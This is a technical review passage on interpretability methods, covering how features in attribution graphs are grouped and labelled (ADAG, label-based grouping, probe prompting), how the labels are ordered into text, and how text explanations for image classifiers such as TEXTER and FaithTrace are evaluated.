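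| Concept in the protocol | Factor on the odds of ending early |
|---|---|
| Earlier treatment within a specific time window | 1.25 |
| Specific tumour stage or grade | 1.25 |
| Specific drug names or classes | 0.65 |
| Severe or advanced disease | 0.70 |
| Specific cancer subtypes or anatomical sites | 0.78 |
| 30 other concepts combined | 1.92 |

The product is 1.06, which gives a probability of 0.52, so the probe correctly predicted that the trial would end early. But the five concepts that the explanation names would give odds of only 0.55 by themselves, which would predict completion. The 30 concepts in the last row changed the prediction to early ending. An explanation can therefore account for every part of a prediction and still mislead a reader about which concepts decided it.

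A feature's label can be wrong even when its contribution to the output is calculated exactly. For one feature labelled "specific cancer subtypes or anatomical sites", the passage given as evidence was "Limited legal capacity or legal incapacity".

On trial completion, deleting the passages cited in the explanation changed the probe's prediction 2.6 times as much as deleting random passages. The ratios were 1.4 and 1.2 for two large language models that gave reasons for their own predictions. Shen also built a more accurate probe that uses the strength of each latent, which scored 69.3% on trial completion, compared with 64.8% for the simpler probe, after adjusting for unequal group sizes. However, its five largest contributions made up only 2 to 3% of a prediction, so no short list of contributions could explain the prediction.

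The factors explain the probe's prediction. Llama only supplies the activations, and it might use quite different features if someone asked it the same question. The weights also reflect associations in past trials, so a factor of 0.65 for drug names does not mean that adding a drug's name to a protocol would help a trial finish.

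## How are features with similar roles merged under one label?

A pruned graph is still too large to read one feature at a time. Ameisen and colleagues report that it often contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Many of the nodes are near-duplicates, because a large dictionary can contain several features for one concept, each active in slightly different contexts, and the graph has a separate node for every token position at which a feature is active. An explanation that listed every node would repeat labels such as "Texas" many times.

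A group can also be a better unit than a single feature for explaining an output. If Golimblevskaia and colleagues are right, several transcoder features can matter together even when none matters much alone.

The hard part is deciding which features are similar enough to share a label. Two features can respond to the same word but push the output in opposite directions, or have the same effect on the output while responding to different words.

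### Supernodes made by hand

Ameisen and colleagues group features into supernodes by hand. When their model completes a prompt with the acronym "DAG", three features are active on the word "Digital", responding to it in different contexts or with different capitalisation. The researchers treat the three as one because the acronym depends only on the word's first letter and all three have positive edges to the same later features.

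The researchers have no fixed rule for grouping features. Sometimes they group features that are active in similar contexts, and sometimes features that promote similar tokens or have similar edges. They generally want the features in a group, called a supernode, to promote one another and to affect later features in the same direction. They also tried clustering features automatically by decoder vectors or by edges, but no automatic method covered all the groupings they needed.

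In the graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one supernode contains features for "Michael", a feature for the full name, features for other celebrities, and polysemantic features that respond to Michael Jordan. One of the polysemantic features is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan", but it belongs in the group because only its response to the name matters on this prompt. A supernode's label can therefore be accurate for one prompt without being an accurate general description of its features.

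Researchers choose the basis for each group according to the claim they want to make about the mechanism, so the groups can reflect their expectations. Someone who expects an intermediate step will look for features to put in it, and someone with a different expectation might divide the same graph differently. An automatic method at least applies one rule to every feature, although people still have to choose the rule.

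### Grouping features by what they do

ADAG, Arora and colleagues' program for tracing and labelling neurons, groups neurons by which words of a prompt activate them and how they change the output. People who label features by hand usually look at the text around a feature's strongest activations and the tokens its vector directly promotes. Both kinds of evidence cover only the feature's immediate surroundings.

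Arora and colleagues measured how much this leaves out. They took 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and traced their strongest activations back to the text. The eight preceding tokens explained these activations well only in the first three layers. They also looked for the neuron in each layer that contributed most to the next token. In the earliest layer, this neuron was at a position before the one making the prediction more than half the time.

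ADAG therefore traces each neuron back to the whole prompt and forward to the output. For each neuron *f* and prompt, it computes an input attribution for every token *i* and an output contribution for every likely next token *j*:

$$\text{in}_i(f) = \mathbf{x}_i \cdot \frac{\partial a_f}{\partial \mathbf{x}_i}, \qquad \text{out}_j(f) = a_f\,\frac{\partial m_j}{\partial a_f}$$

Here **x**<sub>i</sub> is the token's initial vector, *a<sub>f</sub>* is the neuron's activation and *m<sub>j</sub>* is the logit of the next token *j*. Both formulas are versions of activation times gradient, and the gradients come from RelP. The two lists of numbers together form the neuron's attribution profile. The program leaves out the start-of-text marker, which receives most of the attribution in later layers.

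To compare two neurons, ADAG calculates the cosine similarity of their input attributions, *r*<sub>in</sub>, and of their output contributions, *r*<sub>out</sub>. Cosine similarity is 1 for lists with the same proportions, 0 for unrelated lists and −1 for opposite ones. The program replaces negative values with zero and takes the harmonic mean:

$$s = \frac{2\,r_{\text{in}}\,r_{\text{out}}}{r_{\text{in}} + r_{\text{out}}}$$

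The following profiles are invented. The first three columns of numbers are input attributions, and the last three are output contributions.

| Neuron | "capital" | "state" | "Dallas" | Austin | Texas | Oklahoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 |

Neurons A and B have an input similarity of 0.96 and an output similarity of 0.99. The harmonic mean is 0.98, so they will probably end up in the same group. Neurons A and C respond to the prompt in almost the same way, with an input similarity of 0.99, but C lowers the logits that A raises. Their output similarity is −0.90, which the program replaces with zero, so their harmonic mean is also zero.

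A plain average would separate A and C less reliably. Their average would be low, about 0.04, but the clustering step needs values that are never negative. Rescaling the averages to run from 0 to 1 is one way to get them, and it would raise the score for A and C to 0.52. If C opposed A less completely, with an output similarity of −0.3, the plain average would be 0.34 even without rescaling, while the harmonic mean would stay at zero. The harmonic mean also separates neurons with unrelated effects, since an input similarity of 0.99 and an output similarity of 0.10 give only 0.18.

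Separating A from C matters because ADAG describes a group by the average of its members' profiles. A contributes 3 to the logit for "Austin" and C contributes −2, so their average contribution is 0.5. A label based on that average would leave out two sizeable effects.

The program repeats the comparison for every prompt in a collection and averages the scores over the prompts on which both neurons remained after pruning. Two neurons that never appear together get a similarity of zero, even if they have the same role on different prompts. If they appear together on only one prompt, their similarity depends entirely on that prompt.

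### From similarities to groups

The similarities form a table *S* with a row and a column for every neuron. ADAG divides the neurons into groups by spectral clustering, which treats the table as a network with stronger links between more similar neurons. It computes

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} S D^{-1/2}$$

where *D* contains each neuron's total similarity to the others. The eigenvectors of *L* with the *k* smallest eigenvalues give every neuron *k* coordinates, and neurons with strong links to one another end up close together. An ordinary clustering method, k-means, then sorts the neurons into *k* groups by these coordinates.

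Arora and colleagues tested each part of this design on questions about state capitals, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They wanted groups with similar members, reasonably even sizes and no members with opposite effects. The table gives their results for 64 groups. Unevenness is the standard deviation of the group sizes divided by the average size. The silhouette score compares how close neurons are to their own group with how close they are to the nearest other group, and ranges from −1 to 1. The last column gives the share of neuron pairs within a group that have opposite effects on every output.

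| Method | Unevenness | Silhouette | Opposing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG (harmonic mean) | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| Plain mean, negative values set to zero | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| Plain mean, rescaled | 0.54 | 0.04 | 1.5% |
| Harmonic mean, without dividing by *D* | 3.05 | 0.20 | 11.7% |
| Plain mean, negative values set to zero, without dividing by *D* | 2.04 | 0.27 | 5.2% |
| k-means on the two profiles joined together | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |
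| Spectral clustering on the joined profiles | 7.12 | −0.18 | 22.5% |

The harmonic mean helps, but dividing by *D* helps more. Without that division, group sizes become very uneven and opposing neurons end up in the same group, even though their direct similarity is zero. This can happen in a very large group because each opposing neuron is similar to other members. The last method in the table has an unevenness of 7.12, close to the value of about 7.9 for a single group containing every neuron.

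The silhouette score of 0.19 is low, so the boundaries between ADAG's groups are not sharp. The 0.0% figure is also too favourable, because it counts only pairs of neurons that have opposite effects on every output. It would not count two neurons that both raise "Austin" but push "Texas" in opposite directions.

### Writing and scoring a label for a group

ADAG generates two descriptions for each group and scores them by simulation, as Bills and colleagues did for single neurons. For the input description, a version of Llama 8B trained for this task receives the prompts with the most important tokens marked and describes what activates the group. A second trained model, the simulator, predicts the importance of every token.

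For the outputs, Claude Haiku 4.5 receives the likely next tokens for each prompt, with the group's contributions scaled to whole numbers from −10 to 10. It describes the pattern, then predicts the contributions from the description alone. The program generates several descriptions of each kind and keeps the best one. Claude Opus 4.6 then condenses the two selected descriptions into a short label.

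Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with an expert's, using eight groups that people had already made for the Dallas question. For inputs, the language model's descriptions averaged 0.774 and the expert's averaged 0.779. For outputs, the language model's averaged 0.812 and the expert's averaged 0.648. Results varied between groups: the language model's descriptions scored higher than the expert's on the outputs of the "state" group (0.810 against 0.477), but lower on the inputs of the "say Austin" group (0.437 against 0.665).

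The comparison favours the language model in two ways. It had 20 attempts at each description, and Arora and colleagues found that increasing the attempts from 5 to 20 raised the scores substantially. The judge was also a language model, and Parkhamchuk and Payne found that such judges can apply careful human labels badly. The gap for outputs may well be real, because it is large and appears in seven of the eight groups, with a tie in the eighth. A fairer test would also use new prompts, because the descriptions were scored on the same prompts they were based on.

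The labels look less reliable when ADAG makes its own groups. It divided the neurons for the capitals questions into 64 groups, including "Dallas Texas" and "capital city first token". One group mainly promotes "Florida", "Jacksonville" and the start of "Tallahassee", which fits its label, "Florida geography". But the description of the group's inputs mentions "Tucson", "Cedar" and "Birmingham", so the label is plausible only because of the description of the group's outputs.

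The wording of a label can also change from one attempt to the next. The paper lists short labels for the same groups twice, and one group is labelled "Los Angeles California" in the first list and "state tokens" in the second. These labels would lead a reader to quite different conclusions.

The prompts also limit what a label can describe. Arora and colleagues ran ADAG on 150 versions of a prompt that leads Llama to give harmful advice about pills. One group received the label "urgent medication reminders", but their further tests suggested that it helps the model follow instructions in general. Every prompt was about taking pills, so the profiles contained no evidence of a wider role.

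### Grouping features by the meaning of their labels

Patel and colleagues reverse the order, labelling each feature first and then grouping the labels. They use transcoder features from Gemma 2 2B, and GPT-5 mini carries out every step. It writes each label from five activating passages and the tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses.

The grouping takes three passes. In the first, GPT-5 mini receives the labels of the 50 features with the most influence on the output. It names groups and puts features in them, or leaves features ungrouped. In the second, it receives the remaining features in batches of 50 and assigns them to the existing groups where they fit. It can create new groups but is instructed to do so rarely. In the third, it merges groups that mean the same thing, moves misplaced features and removes groups that have nothing to do with the prompt.

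The instructions define which features count as similar and limit group names to five words. Features for a concept, such as Texas, stay separate from features that promote the word, such as "say Texas", and from features that suppress it. Features for grammar or punctuation usually remain ungrouped. The right level of detail depends on the prompt. On the Dallas prompt, features for several Southern states might form one group, while features for Texas stay in their own. If several groups concern other senses of a word, such as financial capital, the model merges them into one group named something like "capital (general)".

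The whole procedure costs about 5 to 60 cents per graph, depending on the graph's size, and can replace one to two hours of human work.

Patel and colleagues compared their groups with groups that people had made for 15 graphs. For every group, a language model wrote a description from its members' labels. They then ran two tests. In feature detection, a judge reads the description and picks the one feature label out of ten that belongs to the group. In text detection, the judge picks the five passages out of ten that activate features in the group.

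| Grouping | Feature detection | Text detection | Features grouped | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 | 6.6 |
| Language model, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 | 7.1 |
| Language model, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 48.5 | 7.1 |
| Language model, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 | 8.3 |
| Language model, all features, no third pass | 92.3% | 82.1% | 250.1 | 11.1 |
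| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% | – | – |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | – | – |

The large advantage of the language model's groups over human groups in feature detection is weak evidence that they are better. The judge matches labels to a description of other labels, and the language model formed its groups by comparing those same labels. People could also use information that the labels don't contain, such as the edges between features. Text detection is a fairer comparison because the judge is given the original passages, and the two kinds of group score about the same on it. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the human groups scored 72.0% and the language model's groups 70.9%.

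Both tests also leave out the most difficult decisions, those between one group and another, because the wrong answers always come from features that the method left ungrouped. If a method merged features for Texas with features for Oklahoma, a judge given the description "Southern states" could still separate the group from features for punctuation, and the score would remain high. Good scores therefore show that the groups have recognisable themes, but not that the boundaries are in the right places. Groups for arithmetic prompts also scored well, although they were too coarse to show how the model adds.

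A more serious concern is that GPT-5 mini is given the prompt and the model's three most likely next tokens while it forms the groups. Its instructions are to produce a graph that highlights the main meaning of the prompt and to remove groups with no clear connection to the reasoning. Because GPT-5 mini can link Dallas to Texas, it will classify a Texas group as relevant, but it could discard a group that played an unexpected part in the answer. This makes the result more plausible, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, but possibly less faithful. The instructions also require group names to come from the feature labels, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

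The method works less well on neurons than on transcoder features. When Patel and colleagues applied it to neurons from the same model, it grouped 22% of them, compared with 60% of transcoder features. They suggest that many neurons don't correspond to a clean concept. ADAG puts every neuron left after pruning into a group. Some neurons may be easier to group by their effects than by a label, but some of ADAG's groups may also contain neurons with no common role.

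### Grouping features by their responses to new prompts

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (November 2025, revised June 2026), Birardi and Paulo test how features respond to changes in wording. Their method uses a cross-layer transcoder with about 2.5 million features for Gemma 2 2B.

A language model lists the main concepts in the original prompt, then writes four or five new prompts, called probes, that use these concepts in similar sentences. For the Dallas prompt, the probes include "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas" and "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The program records each feature's activation on every token of every probe.

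The probes help because a single prompt can be misleading. One feature in layer 20 seems to promote the word "capital". On the Dallas prompt, it is active only on the word "is", so it might seem to detect that word. On the probes, it is also active on "the" and "as", and most strongly on "the" just before "capital city".

Fixed rules then give each feature one of four roles. The program uses a list of 87 English function words, such as "is", "the" and "of", to distinguish them from content words. It checks the rules in the order shown and applies the first one that fits.

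| Role | Rule | Form of the name |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | At least 80% of the peaks fall on the same token, with no other peak token | "Texas" |
| Say X | Peaks fall on function words in at least 90% of the active probes, well above the activation on content words, in layer 7 or later | "Say (Austin)" |
| Relationship | Activation spreads widely over the probe | "(capital) related" |
| Concept | Most other features that respond to content words, and most features in the first layers | "Texas" |

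To measure how widely activation spreads, the program subtracts the average activation from the peak and divides by the peak. It classifies a feature as a relationship feature if the median result across probes is below 0.45. One such feature has activations between 15.6 and 51.1 on the seven words of "The capital city of Delaware is Dover", with an average of 36.0. Its result for this probe is (51.1 − 36.0) / 51.1, or about 0.30. A feature that responds to only one word would score close to 1 on a long probe.

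The program also names features by fixed rules. It names a dictionary or concept feature after the content word on which the feature is most active. For a "Say X" feature, it searches up to seven tokens from the peak for a content word, looking forward from "is" or "the" and backward from "of". It then merges features with the same role and name into a supernode, leaving out those whose role or name is too inconsistent across the probes.

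The graph for the Dallas prompt contained 1,182 features. The program put 458 of them into eight groups: "capital", "state", "Texas", "Dallas", "Austin", "Say (capital)", "Say (Texas)" and "Say (Austin)". A person who annotated a public graph for the same prompt put 21 features into five groups. The automatic groups average 57 features, compared with about four in the annotated graph. Producing a graph and its groups takes 14 to 24 minutes on one graphics processor.

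A researcher can trace every decision to a rule, which isn't possible when a language model forms the groups. But Birardi and Paulo developed the four roles and their thresholds from a small set of trial graphs. Moving any of the main thresholds by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features, so the exact values matter little. The number of roles is harder to justify, because three methods that clustered about 8,000 features by the same measurements, without the rules, favoured 8, 10 and 13 clusters. Birardi and Paulo conclude that the four roles are a deliberate simplification of a finer structure.

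The rules also depend on English. On a French prompt about opposites, the program grouped features incoherently until Birardi and Paulo added a list of French function words.

The names can also be too specific. Birardi and Paulo compared features that appeared in the graphs for two different states. In 77% of cases, the feature was in the same group in both graphs. In another 16%, its group changed to suit the new prompt, for example from "Say (Austin)" to "Say (Sacramento)". Birardi and Paulo consider this change appropriate because the feature promotes whatever the answer is. But a feature that can belong to either group probably has a more general role, such as promoting the name of a capital. If so, "Say (Austin)" describes where the feature was active and wrongly suggests that the feature is specific to Austin.

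### What each method would merge wrongly

All three teams found that intervening on some of their feature groups changes the model's answers, so each kind of similarity seems to capture something the model uses. But the methods make different mistakes.

| | ADAG | Grouping by label | Probe prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes features similar | The same important input tokens and similar effects on the output | Labels with related meanings | The same role and the same name on the probes |
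| Features left out after pruning | None | Those the language model considers irrelevant | Those with inconsistent responses |
| What determines the number of groups | A number chosen by the researcher | The language model, following written instructions | The names that the rules produce |
| Likely wrong merge | Different concepts with the same effect | One subject with different effects | Different meanings or effects that share a word |

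One of ADAG's groups of neurons promotes state names that start with "New", such as New Hampshire, New Mexico and New Jersey. The next token is "New" in each case, so these neurons have nearly the same effect on the output. The group helps explain why the model produced "New", but it doesn't show which state the model had identified. Merging these neurons is therefore wrong if an explanation needs that intermediate step.

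Grouping by label should keep New Mexico and New Jersey apart, but it can merge features with opposite effects. For example, two features that respond to mentions of Texas may both be labelled "Texas", even though one raises the logit for "Austin" and the other lowers it. The language model then has no basis for separating them. The rule about suppressing features helps only when a label mentions suppression. Labels can miss suppression that acts through later layers, because the evidence for it is the list of tokens that the feature suppresses directly. Patel and colleagues also note that their method does not use each feature's layer, token position or connections to other features.

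Probe prompting has the same weakness, because it groups features by their activations without measuring their effect on the output. None of its four roles is for features that suppress an output. It assigns the "Say X" role based on where a feature peaks, so a feature that peaks on "is" just before "Austin" would be named "Say (Austin)" even if it made "Austin" less likely. This problem may be common, since 17 of ADAG's 64 groups for the capitals questions have labels such as "not[southern capitals]", which mark neurons that lower the logits of those answers.

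Names based on single words can also split features that belong together. In a graph about Huckleberry Finn, probe prompting produced one group of 64 features called "Finn" and another of 65 called "uckleberry", a fragment of "Huckleberry". A person or a language model reading the labels would probably have merged the two groups.

Studying features on relevant prompts can help to group them correctly. A label based on the strongest activations of the "synergy" feature from the Michael Jordan graph would probably be "synergy", and a language model would then leave the feature out of the Michael Jordan group. ADAG or the probes could put it in the right group, because ADAG would use only its behaviour on the prompts under study, and the probes would mention Michael Jordan but not synergy. Birardi and Paulo argue more generally that a polysemantic feature can have a single clear meaning within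 a narrow family of prompts.

The three "Digital" features are a simpler case, and all three methods would probably merge them. But a label such as "Digital" would still leave out the first letter, which is what mattered for the acronym. Only ADAG's output description covers the effect on the answer, and it might include this pattern if the collection had acronyms with many different letters.

### Choices that people still make

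In ADAG, people choose the number of groups by hand. Arora and colleagues used 64 for the capitals questions, 20 for the prompts about pills and 256 for two-digit additions. The 64 groups were few enough to put several states that begin with "New" together, but too many to merge some near-duplicates that should have been combined: "not[capital answers]", "not[direct answers]", "not[factual answers]" and "not[geography answers]". The neurons in these groups may differ in ways that matter, but a reader can't tell how from the labels.

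A language model can choose the number of groups itself, but its instructions strongly influence the choice. As Patel and colleagues gave the model more of each graph, the number of features in groups rose from 27 to 208, while the number of groups rose only from 7.1 to 8.3. The most influential features may already cover the main concepts. However, a procedure that names its groups after seeing the first 50 features and discourages new groups would also be expected to produce this result. The two explanations are hard to separate without changing the instructions or the size of the first batch.

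In probe prompting, the choice of concepts matters most. A dictionary or concept feature can only receive a name that appears in one of the probes, and the probes contain the concepts that a language model found in the original prompt. If the model being explained reached "Austin" through a concept missing from the probes, the features for that concept would remain ungrouped or be named after another word. The fixed lists of concepts used to label image neurons had the same limitation.

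## How are labels put in order and turned into text?

After merging, a program has a set of labelled groups and the connections between them. A diagram can show them all at once, but a text has to present the groups in some order. The order can follow how much each group mattered or where it came in the computation. These two orders imply different things, even with the same labels.

### By importance or by position

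If a writer orders groups by importance, phrases such as "mainly because of" and "to a lesser extent" imply that some groups affected the output more than others, but don't show how the groups affected one another. If the writer orders them by position in the computation, "first" and "then" imply that activity in one group led to activity in the next, without showing how much either group mattered.

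Arora and colleagues measured the importance of the groups that ADAG found for the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They set the neurons in one group at a time to zero and recorded the probability of each answer. The table shows six of the results.

| Group set to zero | Probability of "Austin" | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | Austin |
| "capital city first token" | 0.2% or less | Texas |
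| "Dallas Texas" | 52.7% | Austin |
| "capital city initiation" | 87.9% | Austin |
| "state name bias" | 94.1% | Austin |
| "not[southern capitals]" | 98.4% | Austin |

If the labels are ordered by importance, the explanation would be that the model answered "Austin" mainly because of neurons that promote the first token of a capital's name, and less because of neurons for Dallas and Texas. If they are ordered by position, the explanation would be that neurons for Dallas and Texas became active first, and neurons for capitals then led to "Austin".

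When Arora and colleagues removed the most important group, the model answered "Texas", so the information about the state was apparently still there, though the ranking could make Texas look like a minor detail. Removing "Dallas Texas" may have had less effect because other neurons carry some of the same information. A group's rank therefore depends partly on how easily the rest of the network can replace it.

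The ranking also changes between similar questions. For a question whose answer is Sacramento, removing "state name bias" lowered the probability of the right answer to 74.2%, while removing "Los Angeles California" lowered it to 89.1%. Removing one of the other groups usually left it between 93% and 95%. An explanation ordered by importance would put state name bias ahead of California for this question, but well behind Texas for the Dallas question.

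Attribution scores can also make a ranking misleading. With RelP, the scores of all the values in the residual stream at any one layer add up to the logit. Suppose the logit for "Austin" is 20, and 12 of this comes from Dallas features in an early layer, all of it through Texas features in a later layer. The Dallas and Texas features then each account for 60% of the logit, so a text that gives them as two separate reasons counts the same contribution twice.

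Ordering labels by position requires evidence of how the features are connected, and layer numbers alone don't provide it. A feature in layer 5 and another in layer 12 may both contribute to the output without affecting each other. The order of the words in the prompt doesn't provide this evidence either. "Capital" comes before "Dallas" in the question, but the step from Dallas to Texas has to come before the step from Texas to its capital.

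Arora and colleagues summarise earlier work on this question as two steps, in which the model recalls the state and then recalls its capital. Their own groups suggest that the second step may not depend on the first. The group "capital city first token" responds, according to its description, to the word "capital", so it may not depend on Texas at all. It would be more accurate to say that Dallas activated neurons for Texas, the word "capital" activated neurons for naming a capital, and together these neurons raised the logit of "Austin".

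Merging can also leave two groups with no clear order. Suppose a Dallas group has neurons in layers 4 and 12, and a Texas group has neurons in layers 8 and 16. Influence between single neurons always runs forward through the network, but between these groups it could run in both directions, from Dallas in layer 4 to Texas in layer 8, back to Dallas in layer 12 and on to Texas in layer 16. ADAG can produce groups like these because it groups neurons by their attribution profiles and doesn't restrict a group to one layer.

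### From ten neurons to a paragraph

Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, built a pipeline that goes all the way from neurons to text. They used ResNet-18, a small classifier that got only 41.4% of their validation images right. A neuron here is a filter that produces a map of activations over the image, so the program can tell where in the image it was active as well as how strongly. The pipeline has five steps:

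1. Layer-wise relevance propagation scores the neurons, and the program keeps the ten with the highest scores.
2. MILAN supplies a short label for each neuron.
3. The program divides each activation map into a three-by-three grid and lists the cells where the activation is more than half its maximum.
4. It stores the predicted class, the ten labels and their positions in a structured record.
5. GPT-4 turns the record into a few sentences, merging similar labels and positions.

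For a photograph that the classifier labelled "lakeside", the text cites water in the lower half and bottom-right corner, volcanoes and mountains in the upper half, walkways along the bottom, and items with straight features.

The positions are less precise than they sound. Fixed rules replace a list of grid cells with a simpler phrase. "Upper half" means the top two rows and "lower half" means the bottom two, so both include the middle row. The water and the mountains could therefore come from the same part of the picture.

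The order of the reasons in the text is best treated as a matter of style, because the record contains no relevance scores and the instructions to GPT-4 don't mention importance. The wording does seem to rank them. Water comes first, as the reason the classifier chose "lakeside", followed by the mountains it "also noticed" and then, after "additionally", the straight features.

Ten people rated the explanations from 1 to 5. They also rated image captions and the output of NLX-GPT, a model trained to write explanations. Five of the raters were experts who had published on explainable AI, and five were non-experts recruited online.

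| Rating | Captions | NLX-GPT | Pipeline | Pipeline, experts | Pipeline, non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 4.17 | 3.46 | 4.17 | 4.64 | 3.70 |
| Easy to understand | 4.32 | 3.65 | 3.71 | 4.18 | 3.24 |
| Convincing | 2.08 | 2.25 | 3.07 | 3.44 | 2.70 |
| Gives insight into the decision | 1.94 | 2.21 | 3.17 | 3.40 | 2.94 |
| Overall quality | 2.03 | 2.21 | 3.00 | 3.46 | 2.54 |

The pipeline's texts were significantly more convincing than the others, but non-experts still rated them below the middle of the scale. Captions are also easy to beat, since they describe a picture without giving a reason for its classification. These ratings all measure plausibility. Wojciechowski and colleagues tested faithfulness separately by masking neurons and parts of the images.

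### What GPT-4 added and left out

A correct record can still lead to a wrong text, so Wojciechowski and colleagues checked the writing step separately. Non-expert readers compared each text with its record, without seeing the image. The researchers repeated the test using Llama 3 70B, an open model, to generate the texts.

| Readers' judgement | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Adds something that is not in the record | 8% | 46% |
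| Leaves out something important | 44% | 64% |
| Has the positions right | 82% | 82% |
| Is linguistically correct | 96% | 86% |
| Is acceptable overall | 58% | 58% |

Wojciechowski and colleagues suggest that the overall acceptance figure is low because some readers penalised omissions too heavily, given that the task was to summarise. This doesn't explain why readers accepted both models' texts equally often, even though Llama left things out more often than the other model and added unsupported content almost six times as often. Readers' overall acceptance is therefore a poor check on whether a text matches its record.

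Some omissions are harmless. If two neurons both respond to water, the text needs to mention water only once. Leaving out the neuron with the highest relevance would be much worse, but GPT-4 can't deliberately avoid this because it doesn't receive the relevance scores.

A more serious omission comes from the instructions, which tell GPT-4 to leave out any labels it decides don't fit the class and never to mention having done so. They give "animal heads" as an example of a label to drop for the class "dentist". In the worked example that follows, the record for a lakeside photograph includes "Dogs and guinea pig", but the sample text leaves that label out and cites nature, the ocean, grass and the colour green.

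Suppose "animal heads" really was the most relevant neuron for a photograph classified as "dentist". The label might be wrong, the neuron might be polysemantic, or the classifier might rely on a cue unrelated to dentistry, which is especially likely if the classifier is weak. Anyone checking the classifier would want to know about these problems, but the text would hide them.

GPT-4 removed the least convincing labels before people rated how convincing the explanations were. Some of the pipeline's advantage in these ratings may therefore come from the filter, which makes the texts more plausible but less faithful.

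GPT-4 can also make an odd label fit by reinterpreting it. For a photograph classified as "volcano", one neuron's label was about a gusher of water. GPT-4's text mentions the gusher but adds "which could be interpreted as lava". This interpretation isn't in the labels or their positions, and the neuron may respond only to water.

These omissions are at least recoverable, because the program still has the full record. It could print the missing labels below the text, or report what share of the ten neurons' total relevance the text covers. A share of 90% would suggest a fair summary, while 40% would suggest that the text leaves out too much.

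Wojciechowski and colleagues also tested how stable the texts are by adding random noise to 500 images. They compared the wording using BLEU, which measures shared phrases on a scale from 0 to 100. The texts for the original and noisy images scored 41.3 with light noise and 30.9 with heavy noise, compared with 26.0 for texts about different classes. Heavy noise changed 81% of the predictions, so the explanations should have changed too. The light-noise score is harder to interpret because GPT-4 might word the same record differently on a second attempt, and the test didn't measure this.

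### Combining features into one image

In the 2024 pipeline, each neuron has its own label before GPT-4 combines the labels. Another approach is to combine the features first and then look for words that fit the result, so a writer has no separate labels to drop or reinterpret.

This is how Yamauchi and colleagues arrived at "whisker spots" for the photograph of a cat. After choosing the six features that contributed most to a class, their method, TEXTER, synthesises an image *x′* that maximises

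$$\sum_{j=1}^{6} f_j(x') - \lambda R(x')$$

where *f<sub>j</sub>* is the activation of feature *j*, *R* penalises unnatural images and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The program cuts six patches from the image and passes them through the classifier. A learned mapping turns the results into CLIP vectors, which the program compares with the CLIP vectors of 130 phrases. It returns the three phrases with the highest average similarity.

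A reader can't tell which of the six features a phrase describes. The image may also show mainly the features that are easiest to activate, because it maximises a sum. If one feature can reach an activation of 50 and the others only 5, an image that shows only the first may have the highest sum. The phrases would then describe one feature, even though they are meant to describe all six.

As in CLIP-Dissect, the explanation depends on the list of phrases. For every image, GPT-3.5 generates 100 phrases from the class name alone, and a model given the image generates 30 more. Most of the phrases therefore describe what is typical of the class, and few would fit an unexpected cue such as a watermark. Some phrases don't describe anything visible. For a photograph of two birds from the class "bee-eater", one phrase in the explanation of a transformer classifier was "pair bonding behavior". Yamauchi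 and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier uses relations between the two birds, but the phrase may just have been the closest one available for a picture of two birds.

They compared TEXTER with phrases chosen at random from the same list and with Text-To-Concept, the earlier method that had produced "cushions". These are the results for the ResNet-50 classifier:

| Test | Random phrases | Text-To-Concept | TEXTER |
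|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to TEXTER's synthesised image | 0.231 | 0.231 | 0.238 |
| Similarity to the original photograph | 0.308 | 0.317 | 0.311 |
| Class score as the matching region is added to a blank image (higher is better) | 0.482 | 0.481 | 0.490 |
| Class score as the matching region is removed (lower is better) | 0.300 | 0.308 | 0.280 |

The first row is weak evidence, because TEXTER chooses its phrases by their similarity to that same image. The last two rows are more independent. For each phrase, another model marks the matching region of the photograph, and the program gradually adds or removes that region. TEXTER did best on both tests for all five classifiers, but for ResNet-50 it was only slightly better than random phrases. Yamauchi and colleagues point out that the tests also can't distinguish between phrases that refer to the same region, such as a cat's body and its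 striped pattern.

### Choosing phrases by their effect on the class

TEXTER measures how well a phrase matches an image, so it doesn't test whether the phrase is related to the class score. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) addresses this with a successor called FaithTrace, which uses the same kind of phrase list but doesn't select features or synthesise an image.

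Let **z** be the classifier's internal vector for the photograph, and *s*(**z**, *t*) its similarity to phrase *t* after the mapping into CLIP's space. The program finds the direction in which a small change to **z** would increase this similarity most, then calculates how fast the logit *g<sub>c</sub>* of class *c* changes in that direction:

$$\mathbf{v}_t = \frac{\partial s(\mathbf{z}, t)}{\partial \mathbf{z}}, \qquad \text{score}(t) = \nabla g_c(\mathbf{z}) \cdot \frac{\mathbf{v}_t}{\lVert \mathbf{v}_t \rVert}$$

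In a made-up example with two dimensions, the gradient of the logit is (3, 1). A phrase with direction (0.6, 0.8) scores 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. Another phrase, with direction (−0.6, 0.8), scores −1.8 + 0.8 = −1.0. Moving the vector towards this second phrase would make the class less likely, so the program would reject it even if it described the photograph better.

The next table shows how often each method's top phrase had a negative score across 1,000 photographs per classifier. The DINO versions learned their internal features without category labels, and ViT is a vision transformer.

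| Classifier | Random phrases | Text-To-Concept | TEXTER | FaithTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.0% | 43.8% | 30.9% | 3.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 85.5% | 39.0% | 25.4% | 3.6% |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 35.4% | 29.9% | 2.3% |
| ViT | 62.1% | 42.1% | 27.4% | 0.7% |
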